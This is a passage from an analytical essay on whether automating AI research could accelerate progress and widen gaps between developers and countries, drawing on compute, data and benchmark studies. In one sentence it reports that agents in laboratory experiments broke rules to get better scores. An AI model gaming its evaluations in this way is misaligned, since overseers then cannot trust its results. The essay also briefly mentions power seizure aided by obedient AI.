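But the models the companies were trying to improve also became much larger. The second version therefore counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best model, and these became more expensive. It gives an elasticity of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers can't replace experiments at all.

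The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments a company can run, but estimating the second version requires actual data on that number. The ratio is also doubtful, since Epoch AI estimates that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute that year. Even the first result depends on how they calculate prices, and one alternative calculation lowers it to 0.89, just below 1.

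The usual reply is that researchers can get around this bottleneck by running smaller experiments. If tests on a model a thousandth of the size are informative enough, a company can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size test. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't remove the bottleneck. To remove it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large tests from small ones.

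A company can also buy more chips, but progress would then depend again on outside inputs, which may not keep growing as they have. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page links to an article arguing that this debate needs experiments because the existing data are unreliable. Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment in which a laboratory randomly gives its teams different numbers of researchers and amounts of computing power, then compares their progress. A less expensive option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would add almost nothing, automating them wouldn't add much either.

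### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Some algorithms save far more computing power in large training runs than in small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* because an earlier study had found that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small model to see how much each had contributed. Together, the improvements they tested cut the computing power needed for training by less than a factor of ten.

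Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older network design, at several sizes. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. Extending that trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a saving of about 350-fold. Another 3.7-fold came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

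As a result, some apparent algorithmic progress comes from growth in computing power. If a company uses the same modern design every year but keeps doubling the size of its training runs, its models will seem to gain algorithmic efficiency each year when compared with an LSTM, because the design's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. The same models may show no gain when compared with an ordinary transformer.

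If a company automated its researchers but froze its training compute, it might lose much of the yearly progress assumed in the calibration. Cunningham and colleagues list a rate of 1.5-fold a year for small training runs, which would raise the threshold in their calculation to over 40% per index point. This is probably too pessimistic, since a company that froze its compute today would do so at a very large scale. The 1.5-fold rate also comes from models with at most 29 million parameters, in a study that stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became important.

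Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the finding could make an acceleration either less or more likely. If compute stays fixed, the past rate of progress overstates what to expect. But larger training runs might make new kinds of algorithms useful, and researchers may have had little chance to look for those yet. If an acceleration began after another large increase in compute, there could be many more improvements left to find. Forethought thinks the benefits of reinforcement learning probably also depend on scale, though nobody has measured how.

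This is a good reason to distrust simple extrapolation, but it supports the case for acceleration only if somebody builds the larger computers first. Cunningham and colleagues' own reply is that researchers short of compute would look for algorithms suited to smaller runs. That reply doesn't depend on larger computers, but it is untested.

Scale-dependence also weakens the case for relying on small experiments. If an idea cuts the computing power needed by 10% in a small test but by a factor of ten in a large one, an automated researcher that tests only small models may discard it. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on computing power could therefore slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use.

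### Better data

Much of what economists count as algorithmic progress may come from better training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge points out that Qwen3 performs far better than the much older Llama 2 despite having almost the same design. He thinks this is mainly because Qwen3's developers trained it on far more material resembling the tasks people care about, such as mathematics and code. He admits that this is a judgment from experience, and proposes testing it by training old and new designs on both old and new data.

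In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han ran a small version of that test. They trained small models using different combinations of model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. The newest data cut the computing power needed for a given score 12-fold, while the newest recipe cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were largely independent, so a better dataset usually helped whichever recipe they used.

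The test probably overstates the importance of data for the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so its developers have to choose its training data carefully, whereas a large one can learn from a lot of poor material. Patel and Han also say that many changes to model design mattered mainly because they made large training runs possible, which a test on small models can't show. The scores came from ten fairly easy benchmarks, and programming tests might have favoured different data.

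If better data did drive much of the progress, that progress may be hard to repeat. Most of the newer collections are better selections from the same scrape of the web. Developers can improve their selection from a fixed set of pages only so much, and better algorithms wouldn't supply information that the pages lack.

However, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt told Patel and Han that automated researchers could do much of this work. An agent can filter a dataset, train a small model on it, check the score and try again. Agents already do this kind of well-defined search well. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI could help build reinforcement learning environments, though they expect filtering web pages to give a one-time boost.

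This reply is convincing for programming and mathematics, but less so for work that AI can't easily practise, such as running an election campaign. A shortage of data could therefore limit any acceleration to narrow capabilities.

### Work that has to happen in order

A million automated researchers may duplicate each other's work. Tadepalli's calibration accounts for duplication only at the levels laboratories have already experienced, because the returns come from years when staff grew about 2.4-fold annually. If AI multiplied the research workforce a thousandfold, duplication would probably get worse. The efficiency return is 1.07, so a 7% drop would take it below the threshold.

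Some steps also have to wait for others. A researcher can't analyse an experiment before it finishes, and a new model can't help with research until somebody has trained and tested it. In Burtsev's model, these waits limit how fast even a self-amplifying process can go. If each improvement leads to another only 1.2 times as large and a development cycle takes six months, then even at best the effect takes nearly two years to double.

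One reply is that AI can work faster as well as in greater numbers. Claude traced a fault in two hours when a person would have needed two or three days, and extra staff might not have shortened that step at all. Agents can also make good use of long runs. In the *Infrathon* comparison, one long run usually beat the best of several short runs that used the same total computing time.

But faster thinking by researchers doesn't speed up a training run or a large experiment. As agents speed up the rest of the work, waiting for results will take up a growing share of each cycle, unless companies find ways to learn from shorter runs. It is therefore important to measure the time from a new idea to a working successor, which neither calibration includes.

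### What forecasters were asked

Forecasters have also given probabilities and dates, but for different events. METR's 2025 pilot study covered the growth of effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency. As Cunningham and colleagues report it, experts gave a median 20% chance that this growth would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, gave it 8%.

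This question is about the pace of AI progress, so a yes answer wouldn't prove that AI had replaced researchers. A surge in chip purchases could produce the same result. The forecasts date from August 2025, before most of the improvement in coding agents that the laboratories have since reported.

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 there would be "an AI system powerful enough that it could autonomously build its own successor". That could happen without the acceleration METR asked about, because the successor might be only slightly better, or take just as long to build as it would have taken people. Clark's forecast therefore doesn't contradict the much lower numbers in METR's pilot. His position at Anthropic gives him both better information and a stake in the answer.

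*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In April and May 2026, the median expert on its panel gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

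The gap of about two decades between Clark's date and the panel's isn't an estimate of how long general capability would take once AI could do its own research. The dates come from different people, and the panel may expect research automation much later than Clark does. The institute could get such an estimate by asking its panel when AI would meet the definition of AGI if an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028.

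## Arguments about which competitors would gain

If AI reaches general capability, one developer might get there far ahead of the rest, or several might arrive at about the same time. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of blog posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their nickname for an AI rapidly improving itself. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability", according to a summary quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, and he expected the AI to end up far smarter than anything else.

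### A few big insights or thousands of small ones

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which makes tools for making better tools. It keeps its main improvements to itself and uses them to make its own developers more productive. Eventually its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

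Hanson thought the engineer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that improve one another, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools hadn't made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thought this was because a good tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

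Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's project lacked "recursivity", meaning its output didn't quickly become an input to its next round of work. A mouse makes a programmer a little faster but no more intelligent, whereas a better AI researcher can do the next round of AI research itself. Hanson wasn't persuaded that AI systems would build on their earlier successes any more than human teams with good tools do.

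They also disagreed about what intelligence consists of. In a conversation with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2016), Hanson said that the human brain seems to contain many modules with different structures. If so, no small set of discoveries would improve everything at once. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he also admired Cyc, a project to enter knowledge into a computer by hand, because he thought AI learned slowly mainly for lack of knowledge. The other side thought a few learning algorithms might be enough for an AI to teach itself the rest.

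Hanson's view fits the case where general capability accumulates from many separate pieces, because developers can buy, trade and copy those pieces, making it hard for anyone to get far ahead. If AI research is automated, one project could find the crucial improvements and use them to find more, which fits Yudkowsky's view.

Large language models fit each view only in part. A single network design learned many different jobs, which counts against the expectation of separate modules. But the models also needed an enormous amount of human writing and many expert-made exercises, much as Hanson's emphasis on knowledge would suggest. They have also made it harder to imagine a tiny team winning, because trying would now take billions of dollars' worth of computing power. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* criticises Yudkowsky's apparent belief that an organisation as small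 as his own institute could beat Google or the US Department of Defense to human-level AI.

The size of an insight doesn't determine who benefits from it. The transformer was a big insight, but Google published it, and competitors used it too. A company could also find a thousand small improvements and keep them all secret. Hanson allowed for this. He thought the gains from farming and industry were much less lopsided than those from the origin of life, mainly because information had become easier to copy.

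### Drexler's case and a contrary one

Drexler's view of AI as a collection of services also suggests that many developers could share the gains. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson explains that his own argument is about innovations, which rarely come in very large lumps, while Drexler's is about tasks. If each AI system does a limited job, the best developer of software for grading planks has no particular advantage at reading X-rays. Different companies can lead in different services, and a customer can combine services from several companies.

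The argument that specialized AI services would let many companies gain is less convincing if all the services depend on the same few pretrained models. Thousands of companies could still adapt a model to particular jobs, but only the few that can afford to train one would control the models the others build on.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a much less even outcome. They warn that if AI progress starts to accelerate by itself, even a small difference in technical skill between developers could become a large difference in power. Several generations of models could arrive in a short time, so a developer that starts slightly ahead might soon have models far more capable than anyone else's. They ask readers to imagine Anthropic or the US government in that position.

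This warning is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the equations, which model AI progress as a whole and don't include a rival. Whether a lead would grow also depends on how quickly a rival could copy the leader's advances.

### How gains spread

Publishing a result can help competitors even if it leaves out the details, because a follower that knows an approach works can skip many of the failures that came before it. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model trained to reason at length, it included a graph of how performance improved with more computing power per answer. According to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the announcement by itself made similar systems much easier to reproduce. The Chinese company DeepSeek then built its R1 model by copying American training techniques and improving on them.

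Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. They may have to leave the code behind, but they still remember which experiments failed. This probably matters most for research judgment, which is hard to write down.

Suppliers of training tasks can spread gains between developers even if no one leaks a secret. Developers buy data and training tasks from outside companies such as Surge AI and Scale AI. A supplier that learns to build a good simulated accounting office for one developer can build another for a rival, unless a contract forbids it. One developer would then find it hard to keep the accumulated gains to itself, because much of the work would happen at companies that want to sell it to everyone.

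A rival can also pay for access to a model, record how it solves problems, and train its own model to imitate the solutions. In its office-work experiment, Surge AI trained a model on successful attempts by another developer's model. But imitation may transfer less capability than it appears to. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, a small model trained this way learned mathematics but became much worse at following instructions. The outputs also don't show how the original model was trained, so the imitator may have to wait for the leader's next model before it can improve again.

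### What keeps a leader ahead

A company that copies a method still needs enough computing power to use it. If a method helps only in a $10 billion training run, a company with $1 billion gains little from knowing about it. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable algorithms have favoured large training runs, which suggests that leaks help rich followers more than poor ones.

A leader can also stop rivals from imitating its best model's answers by keeping the model for its own researchers, as UberTool planned to do with its tools. Anthropic's staff, for example, were already using an unreleased model in October. But a company that does this earns nothing from customers who would have paid for the better model.

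Revenue can help a leader extend its lead, because a company that earns more can buy more chips and data for its next model. However, Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies still fund most of their spending with outside investment, not revenue. A follower with lower sales can therefore keep up as long as investors believe it will make money. If they decide that only the leader will, the follower could fall behind quickly.

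### A five-point lead

Suppose one company leads another by 5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and both gain 15 points a year. The follower then reaches each score four months after the leader. Now the leader automates much of its research, and its rate triples to 45 points a year. The table shows three possible situations a year later.

| What happens | Gap in index points | How far behind the follower is |
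|---|---|---|
| Neither company speeds up | 5 | 4 months |
| Only the leader speeds up | 35 | About 9 months |
| The follower copies fast enough to stay four months behind | 15 | 4 months |

If only the leader speeds up, it gains 30 points more than the follower during the year, so the gap grows from 5 points to 35. If the follower instead stays four months behind, the gap grows to 15 points over the first four months, while the follower repeats the leader's earlier, slower progress. The gap then stays at 15 points because both gain 45 points a year.

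The follower in the last row is no further behind in time, but its disadvantage has tripled. One rough estimate is that each index point makes research staff 9% more productive. At that rate, a 5-point lead would make the leader's staff about 1.5 times as productive as the follower's, a 15-point lead 3.6 times and a 35-point lead 20 times. These figures extrapolate far from a weak estimate, so they aren't forecasts, but they show how a small lead could become more powerful even if copying works as well as it does now.

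A temporary acceleration would affect the two followers very differently. If the leader returned to 15 points a year after its fast year, the follower that copied would be back within 5 points four months later. The follower that didn't copy would stay 35 points behind, or two years and four months of progress at the old pace.

A company with the better model also needs time to put it to use. Installing new software can take an afternoon, but building a factory takes more than four months, so in some industries a follower might have an equally good model before the leader had finished deploying its own. If the acceleration affects only narrow capabilities, the leader might be far ahead at improving algorithms but only slightly ahead at running a hospital.

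### When a lead feeds itself

The example treats each company's pace as given, but a lead may itself affect the pace. Tobias Sytsma of the research organisation RAND models this for two economic blocs. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, follows the gap in the quality of their AI and the gap in how widely they use it. Leaving out the initial head start and shortages of hardware, his equations are

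change in quality gap = β × (use gap) − a × (quality gap)

change in use gap = ρ × (quality gap) − b × (use gap)

Both gaps are logarithms, so equal steps stand for equal percentage differences. The number β shows how much using AI helps a bloc improve it, and ρ shows how much better AI increases its use. The numbers a and b show how quickly the follower would otherwise close each gap by copying and catching up. If a and b are both positive, the lead keeps growing when

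β × ρ > a × b

Suppose a and b are both 0.2 and the two gaps start out equal. The gaps shrink by about 10% a year if β and ρ are both 0.1, but grow by about 10% a year if both are 0.3, even though the follower copies just as quickly. Neither case requires AI to do AI research. Accumulation could therefore produce a lasting winner if customers gave the leader experience that its rivals couldn't get.

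Automated AI research can make the parameter *a* negative, which means a better model directly helps the leader widen the quality gap. The gap then grows even if β and ρ are zero.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with different values. About a fifth ended with the blocs converging, and about half produced a 100-fold income gap within 20 years. In 96% of the cases with a 100-fold gap, the quality gap was self-reinforcing, and in nearly all the others the leader stayed ahead by reinvesting its income in hardware. Where the blocs diverged without reaching a 100-fold gap, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher after 20 years.

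The length of the initial head start hardly affected how often the blocs converged. They converged in about a fifth of cases whether the leader started three months or two years ahead, though longer head starts made extreme gaps more common.

These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities that one country will dominate. He drew each value evenly from a wide range, and five eighths of the range for a was negative, which made the quality gap self-reinforcing in most of the simulations. He also assumed that AI could replace human labour in every task. At the most extreme value of a, he assumed that a quarter of the leader's software speed-up would remain after copying. Nobody has measured how much would remain, but that largely determines whether the 35-point or the 15-point gap in the earlier example is more realistic.

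### Could one country outgrow the others?

Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. Forethought argues that once AI and robots can do most work, a larger economy might grow faster than a smaller one and increase its relative size, because a country could then invest its output in more labour, which would produce more output.

Suppose one country produces twice as much as another, and each country's growth rate is proportional to its output. If the larger initially grows at 20% a year and the smaller at 10%, the larger will produce six times as much as the smaller after four years. With no trade or copying between them, the difference would keep growing.

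Trade makes this much harder for a single country. If the United States produces a quarter of the world's output and everyone else trades freely with each other, the others form a larger economy and outgrow it. A country or alliance would need more than half of world output to win by cutting off trade with the rest. Forethought thinks the US could reach that share by leading in AI, and says that the US and its allies already have it.

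Cutting off trade would also slow growth, because no country makes everything it needs. The US, for example, would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making the machines that print computer chips. Forethought thinks a government might accept a few weeks of slower growth in return for economic dominance, or use the threat of cutting off trade to negotiate better terms. But once a group of countries had excluded everyone else, a majority of the group could exclude the rest, and countries that expected this might refuse to join in the first place. An alliance with a shared ideology might worry less about this, and a single country could stop its own regions from breaking away.

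Forethought considers copying a more serious obstacle. Much of the world's machinery and most of its workers are outside the US, so American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad. For example, an American system might teach workers in a German factory to build better robots, and Germany would then have those robots. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales its own companies wanted to make.

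Forethought therefore tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest only if it made a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely version is that the US and its allies extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power with the help of obedient AI might also make the effort. Cunningham and colleagues also worry that rapid change could briefly give political elites enough extra power to capture institutions.

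A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong thinks secrecy will be much easier. If AI systems do all the research, no human employee will know the important secrets, and rivals will have nobody to recruit as a spy. On this view, even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the world if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

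This is a good reason to expect fewer leaks through staff, but it assumes that AI systems will keep secrets, and agents in the laboratories' own experiments have already broken rules to get better scores. Automation also makes theft more valuable, because a stolen model can do the research itself if the thief has enough computing power to run it, while stolen notes still require researchers to use them. Secrecy about research also doesn't stop customers from studying products they have bought.

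Countries without leading AI companies may still have something the leading countries need. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, suggests they ask what will stay scarce when intelligence is abundant. His examples include ASML's machines, exclusive training data, and the factories and clinical trials needed to turn a drug design into a treatment. European countries, Japan and South Korea are good at this kind of work. The US would still have more bargaining power, and it would have a reason to build its own factories to avoid depending on theirs.

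### Developers and their customers

A country could gain a lot from AI without having a company that develops it. Suppose an AI system saves a manufacturer $10 million a year and costs $1 million a year to run. If only one developer offers such a system, it can charge nearly $10 million and keep most of the benefit. If two developers offer equally good systems, competition should push the price down towards $1 million, leaving most of the benefit with the manufacturer.

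The price the leader can charge depends on how far ahead it is. If the best system saves a manufacturer $10 million, the second-best saves $8 million, and each costs $1 million to provide, the manufacturer gains $7 million by buying the second-best system at cost. The leader can then charge at most about $3 million, for a profit of $2 million, which is the difference between what the two systems save. Rapid copying would shrink that difference, shifting gains from developers to customers and leaving the leader with less money for chips.

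Consumers already seem to get a large share of the gains from AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which people said how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a while. The answers imply benefits well above what the chatbot companies earn. Businesses have reported less benefit so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues also cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected a 1.4% rise in productivity over the next three.

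Customers might lose out later if copying made it unprofitable to develop new models. The same 80,000 Hours interview with Leicht includes the objection that leading companies would have only about four months to sell a new model before a free one undercut it. A company might then spend less on its next model. It might also stop selling its best model and use it to compete with its former customers, which is roughly what Hanson imagined UberTool doing.

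## Measured gaps between competitors

No developer has recently kept the best public model for long. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times between then and June 2026, and that the median leading model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

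Some of these changes were between two models from the same company. On Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro led for seven weeks in the spring of 2026 until OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro replaced it. Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data, counts only 12 changes of lead between companies from March 2023 to November 2026.

Many of the leads are also too small to measure reliably. The best score rises by 14 points a year, or about 2 points in seven weeks, while the uncertainty range for a single recent model is more than 10 points wide. ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 went ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro by one point in June 2026. Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as it adds models and tests, and GPT-5.5 Pro is 0.3 points ahead in another of its tables.

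The count of lead changes leaves out any follower that never takes the lead. Researchers measure how far behind those followers are by comparing their best models with the leaders' earlier ones.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a capability stops being exclusive once an open-weight model has it. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. To measure the gap on a given day, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the last date on which the leading model wasn't significantly better.

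Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Because both scores are uncertain, Epoch AI re-estimated such scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted the open-weight model as having caught up if that model came out ahead at least 5% of the time.

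This is a generous rule. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's main estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points. The best score rises by 14 points a year, so it takes about seven months to gain that much. Six months is therefore probably closer to what most readers would mean by a lag.

Even six months may understate the gap. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though some of that difference may come from outside companies hosting the open-weight models badly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) estimates a smaller gap using Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a rival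 to Epoch AI's. On that index, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched a closed model only 3.4 months older.

#### Hacking tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on computer hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

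AISI also ran longer tests, including a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. In that test, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI considers the long tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The simulated networks also lack the active defenders that a well-protected company would have. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. It warns that the lag may not keep shrinking, because two closed models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were unusually large advances.

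In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on hacking, which is consistent with that warning. Epoch AI used different tests from AISI, so the two results don't establish that the gap grew.

The choice of test makes a large difference. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model on several kinds of work. The table gives some of the scores, in percent, from its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

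| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing public software projects (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building attacks on a browser component (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

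The models score almost the same on the mathematics test because they all get nearly everything right. GLM-5.2 falls far behind on PortBench, which could be because the benchmark is private, so developers can't have trained on it, or because it is harder than the mathematics test. CAISI combined its results, including those from older benchmarks, and judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

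### The United States and China

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* shows that the leading companies have drawn much closer, based on scores from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026, fewer than 25 points separated the top four companies (Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI), compared with about 97 points in the previous year's report. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points, or 2.7%, and Stanford HAI concluded that the gap between the two countries had "effectively closed".

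Under the standard formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. The 2.7% figure is much less meaningful because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, people would vote as before, but the gap would shrink to 1.6%.

Other published percentages have a similar problem. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. The three figures may measure different things, so comparing them could give the false impression that China fell back and then recovered.

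The gap looks larger when measured in time. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. Every model that led Epoch's index in that time was American, whereas Stanford HAI says the two countries traded first place several times. Voters on Arena pick the answer they prefer, and many everyday questions are probably too easy to separate two good models.

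Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, did much better on some tests than on others. It tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But the joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found it significantly below the newest leading models at hacking. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September.

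Researchers also disagree about the trend. In April, CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and saw the gap widening, while Artificial Analysis' scores showed it holding steady. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI, a government body, probably has a political agenda, which is a reason to check its results against others. But its estimate for V4 Pro is close to that of Epoch AI, which scores the model almost the same as GPT-5 from eight months earlier.

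In the latest figures, from late November, the American model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis' index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Tom's Hardware). In June the leading American model had scored 60 and GLM-5.2 had scored 51. The gap doubled from 9 points to 18, but Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between, partly in ways that hurt Chinese models. Tom's Hardware says the Chinese lag could reach nine months.

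### Models missing from the rankings

Public rankings cover only models that outsiders can test. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, during one of OpenAI's internal tests. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was more capable, according to ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack*. That same month, Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 directly behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot appeared to have nearly caught up with OpenAI, but OpenAI was already testing a more capable model internally.

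If a company uses each new model internally for two months before release, and its models improve by 14 points a year, its researchers are working with a model about 2 points better than the public one. At twice that pace, they would be nearly 5 points ahead. This hidden lead matters more for automated research than for most other uses, because the unreleased model can help build the next one. Trailing companies may have unreleased models too, so the true gap could also be smaller than the public one.

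A company can also release a model but limit who can use some of its abilities. ORF Middle East reports that only a few hundred approved organisations can use the American models that are best at hacking. CAISI tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 with some of their safeguards switched off, so the ExploitBench scores in the table measure the models' abilities rather than what an ordinary customer can get from them.

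Rankings may also include models that customers can't use. Shortly after its launch in June, Claude Fable 5 topped Epoch AI's index while Anthropic was suspending access to it because of a US government directive. The ranking was still useful for judging who could build the next model fastest, since Anthropic had built Fable 5, but much less useful for judging what a business could buy that week.

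### Computing power and money

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute differ widely between US and Chinese models but are only loosely related to capability. It estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, and that DeepSeek used about a seventh as many to train V4 Pro, which scores almost the same. It estimates that xAI used more than seven times as many as OpenAI to train Grok 4, which scores about 3 points lower than GPT-5.

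DeepSeek saved more computing power than general progress would account for. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a developer should need a little under half as much computing power after eight and a half months. That leaves a factor of about three unexplained. DeepSeek may have had better methods or data, or learned from other companies' models. The estimate for GPT-5, which Epoch AI labels speculative, could also be wrong.

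A follower can therefore match an old model with much less computing power, but it needs more to get ahead. Chinese developers have been renting Nvidia chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, and the US government has recently tightened the rules on this. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Z.ai delayed releases because it couldn't get enough chips, while data centres in the region had idle capacity. DeepSeek is trying to switch to chips made by the Chinese company Huawei.

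American AI companies also have far more money to spend on chips. Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 20 times the disclosed figure for China, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. The true difference is smaller because these figures exclude Chinese state funding.

Revenue appears just as uneven. Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. Barber and Denain give OpenAI's projected spending on research computing in 2026 as $19 billion, about 180 times as much. Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022, but at that rate it would take more than seven years to reach $19 billion. Investors have so far been willing to fund some of the difference. Z.ai's stock market value rose about tenfold, to $65 billion, in the six months after it went public in January 2026.

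### Learning from rivals' models

The Korea Times reports that on 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said Chinese developers had aggressively used distillation (training on a rival model's answers) to extract capabilities from American models. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware.

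It is quite possible that Chinese developers copied American models on a large scale and that the copying explains only a small part of their progress. A developer could measure the effect of copying by training two versions of a model, one with a rival model's answers and one without, but it has little reason to publish the result.

American companies have recently made their models harder to copy. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, and developers increasingly hide the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. If distillation was important to Chinese models, they should fall further behind. The November scores fit that prediction, but a shortage of chips would also explain them, because the rental rules became stricter at about the same time.

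Kimi K3's weakness at hacking may be a better clue to distillation, which The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises as a possible explanation. American developers block many advanced hacking requests, which would leave a model trained on their models' outputs with few good answers to learn from. However, hacking tests are also harder than Arena's questions, so any model that was somewhat behind would look worse on them.

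American companies build on Chinese models too. The makers of the programming tool Cursor based their coding model on a Chinese open-weight model, according to The Decoder, and Surge AI's office-work model learned partly from Kimi K2.6. These companies didn't need to extract anything in secret because the developers had published the models.

### What users gain

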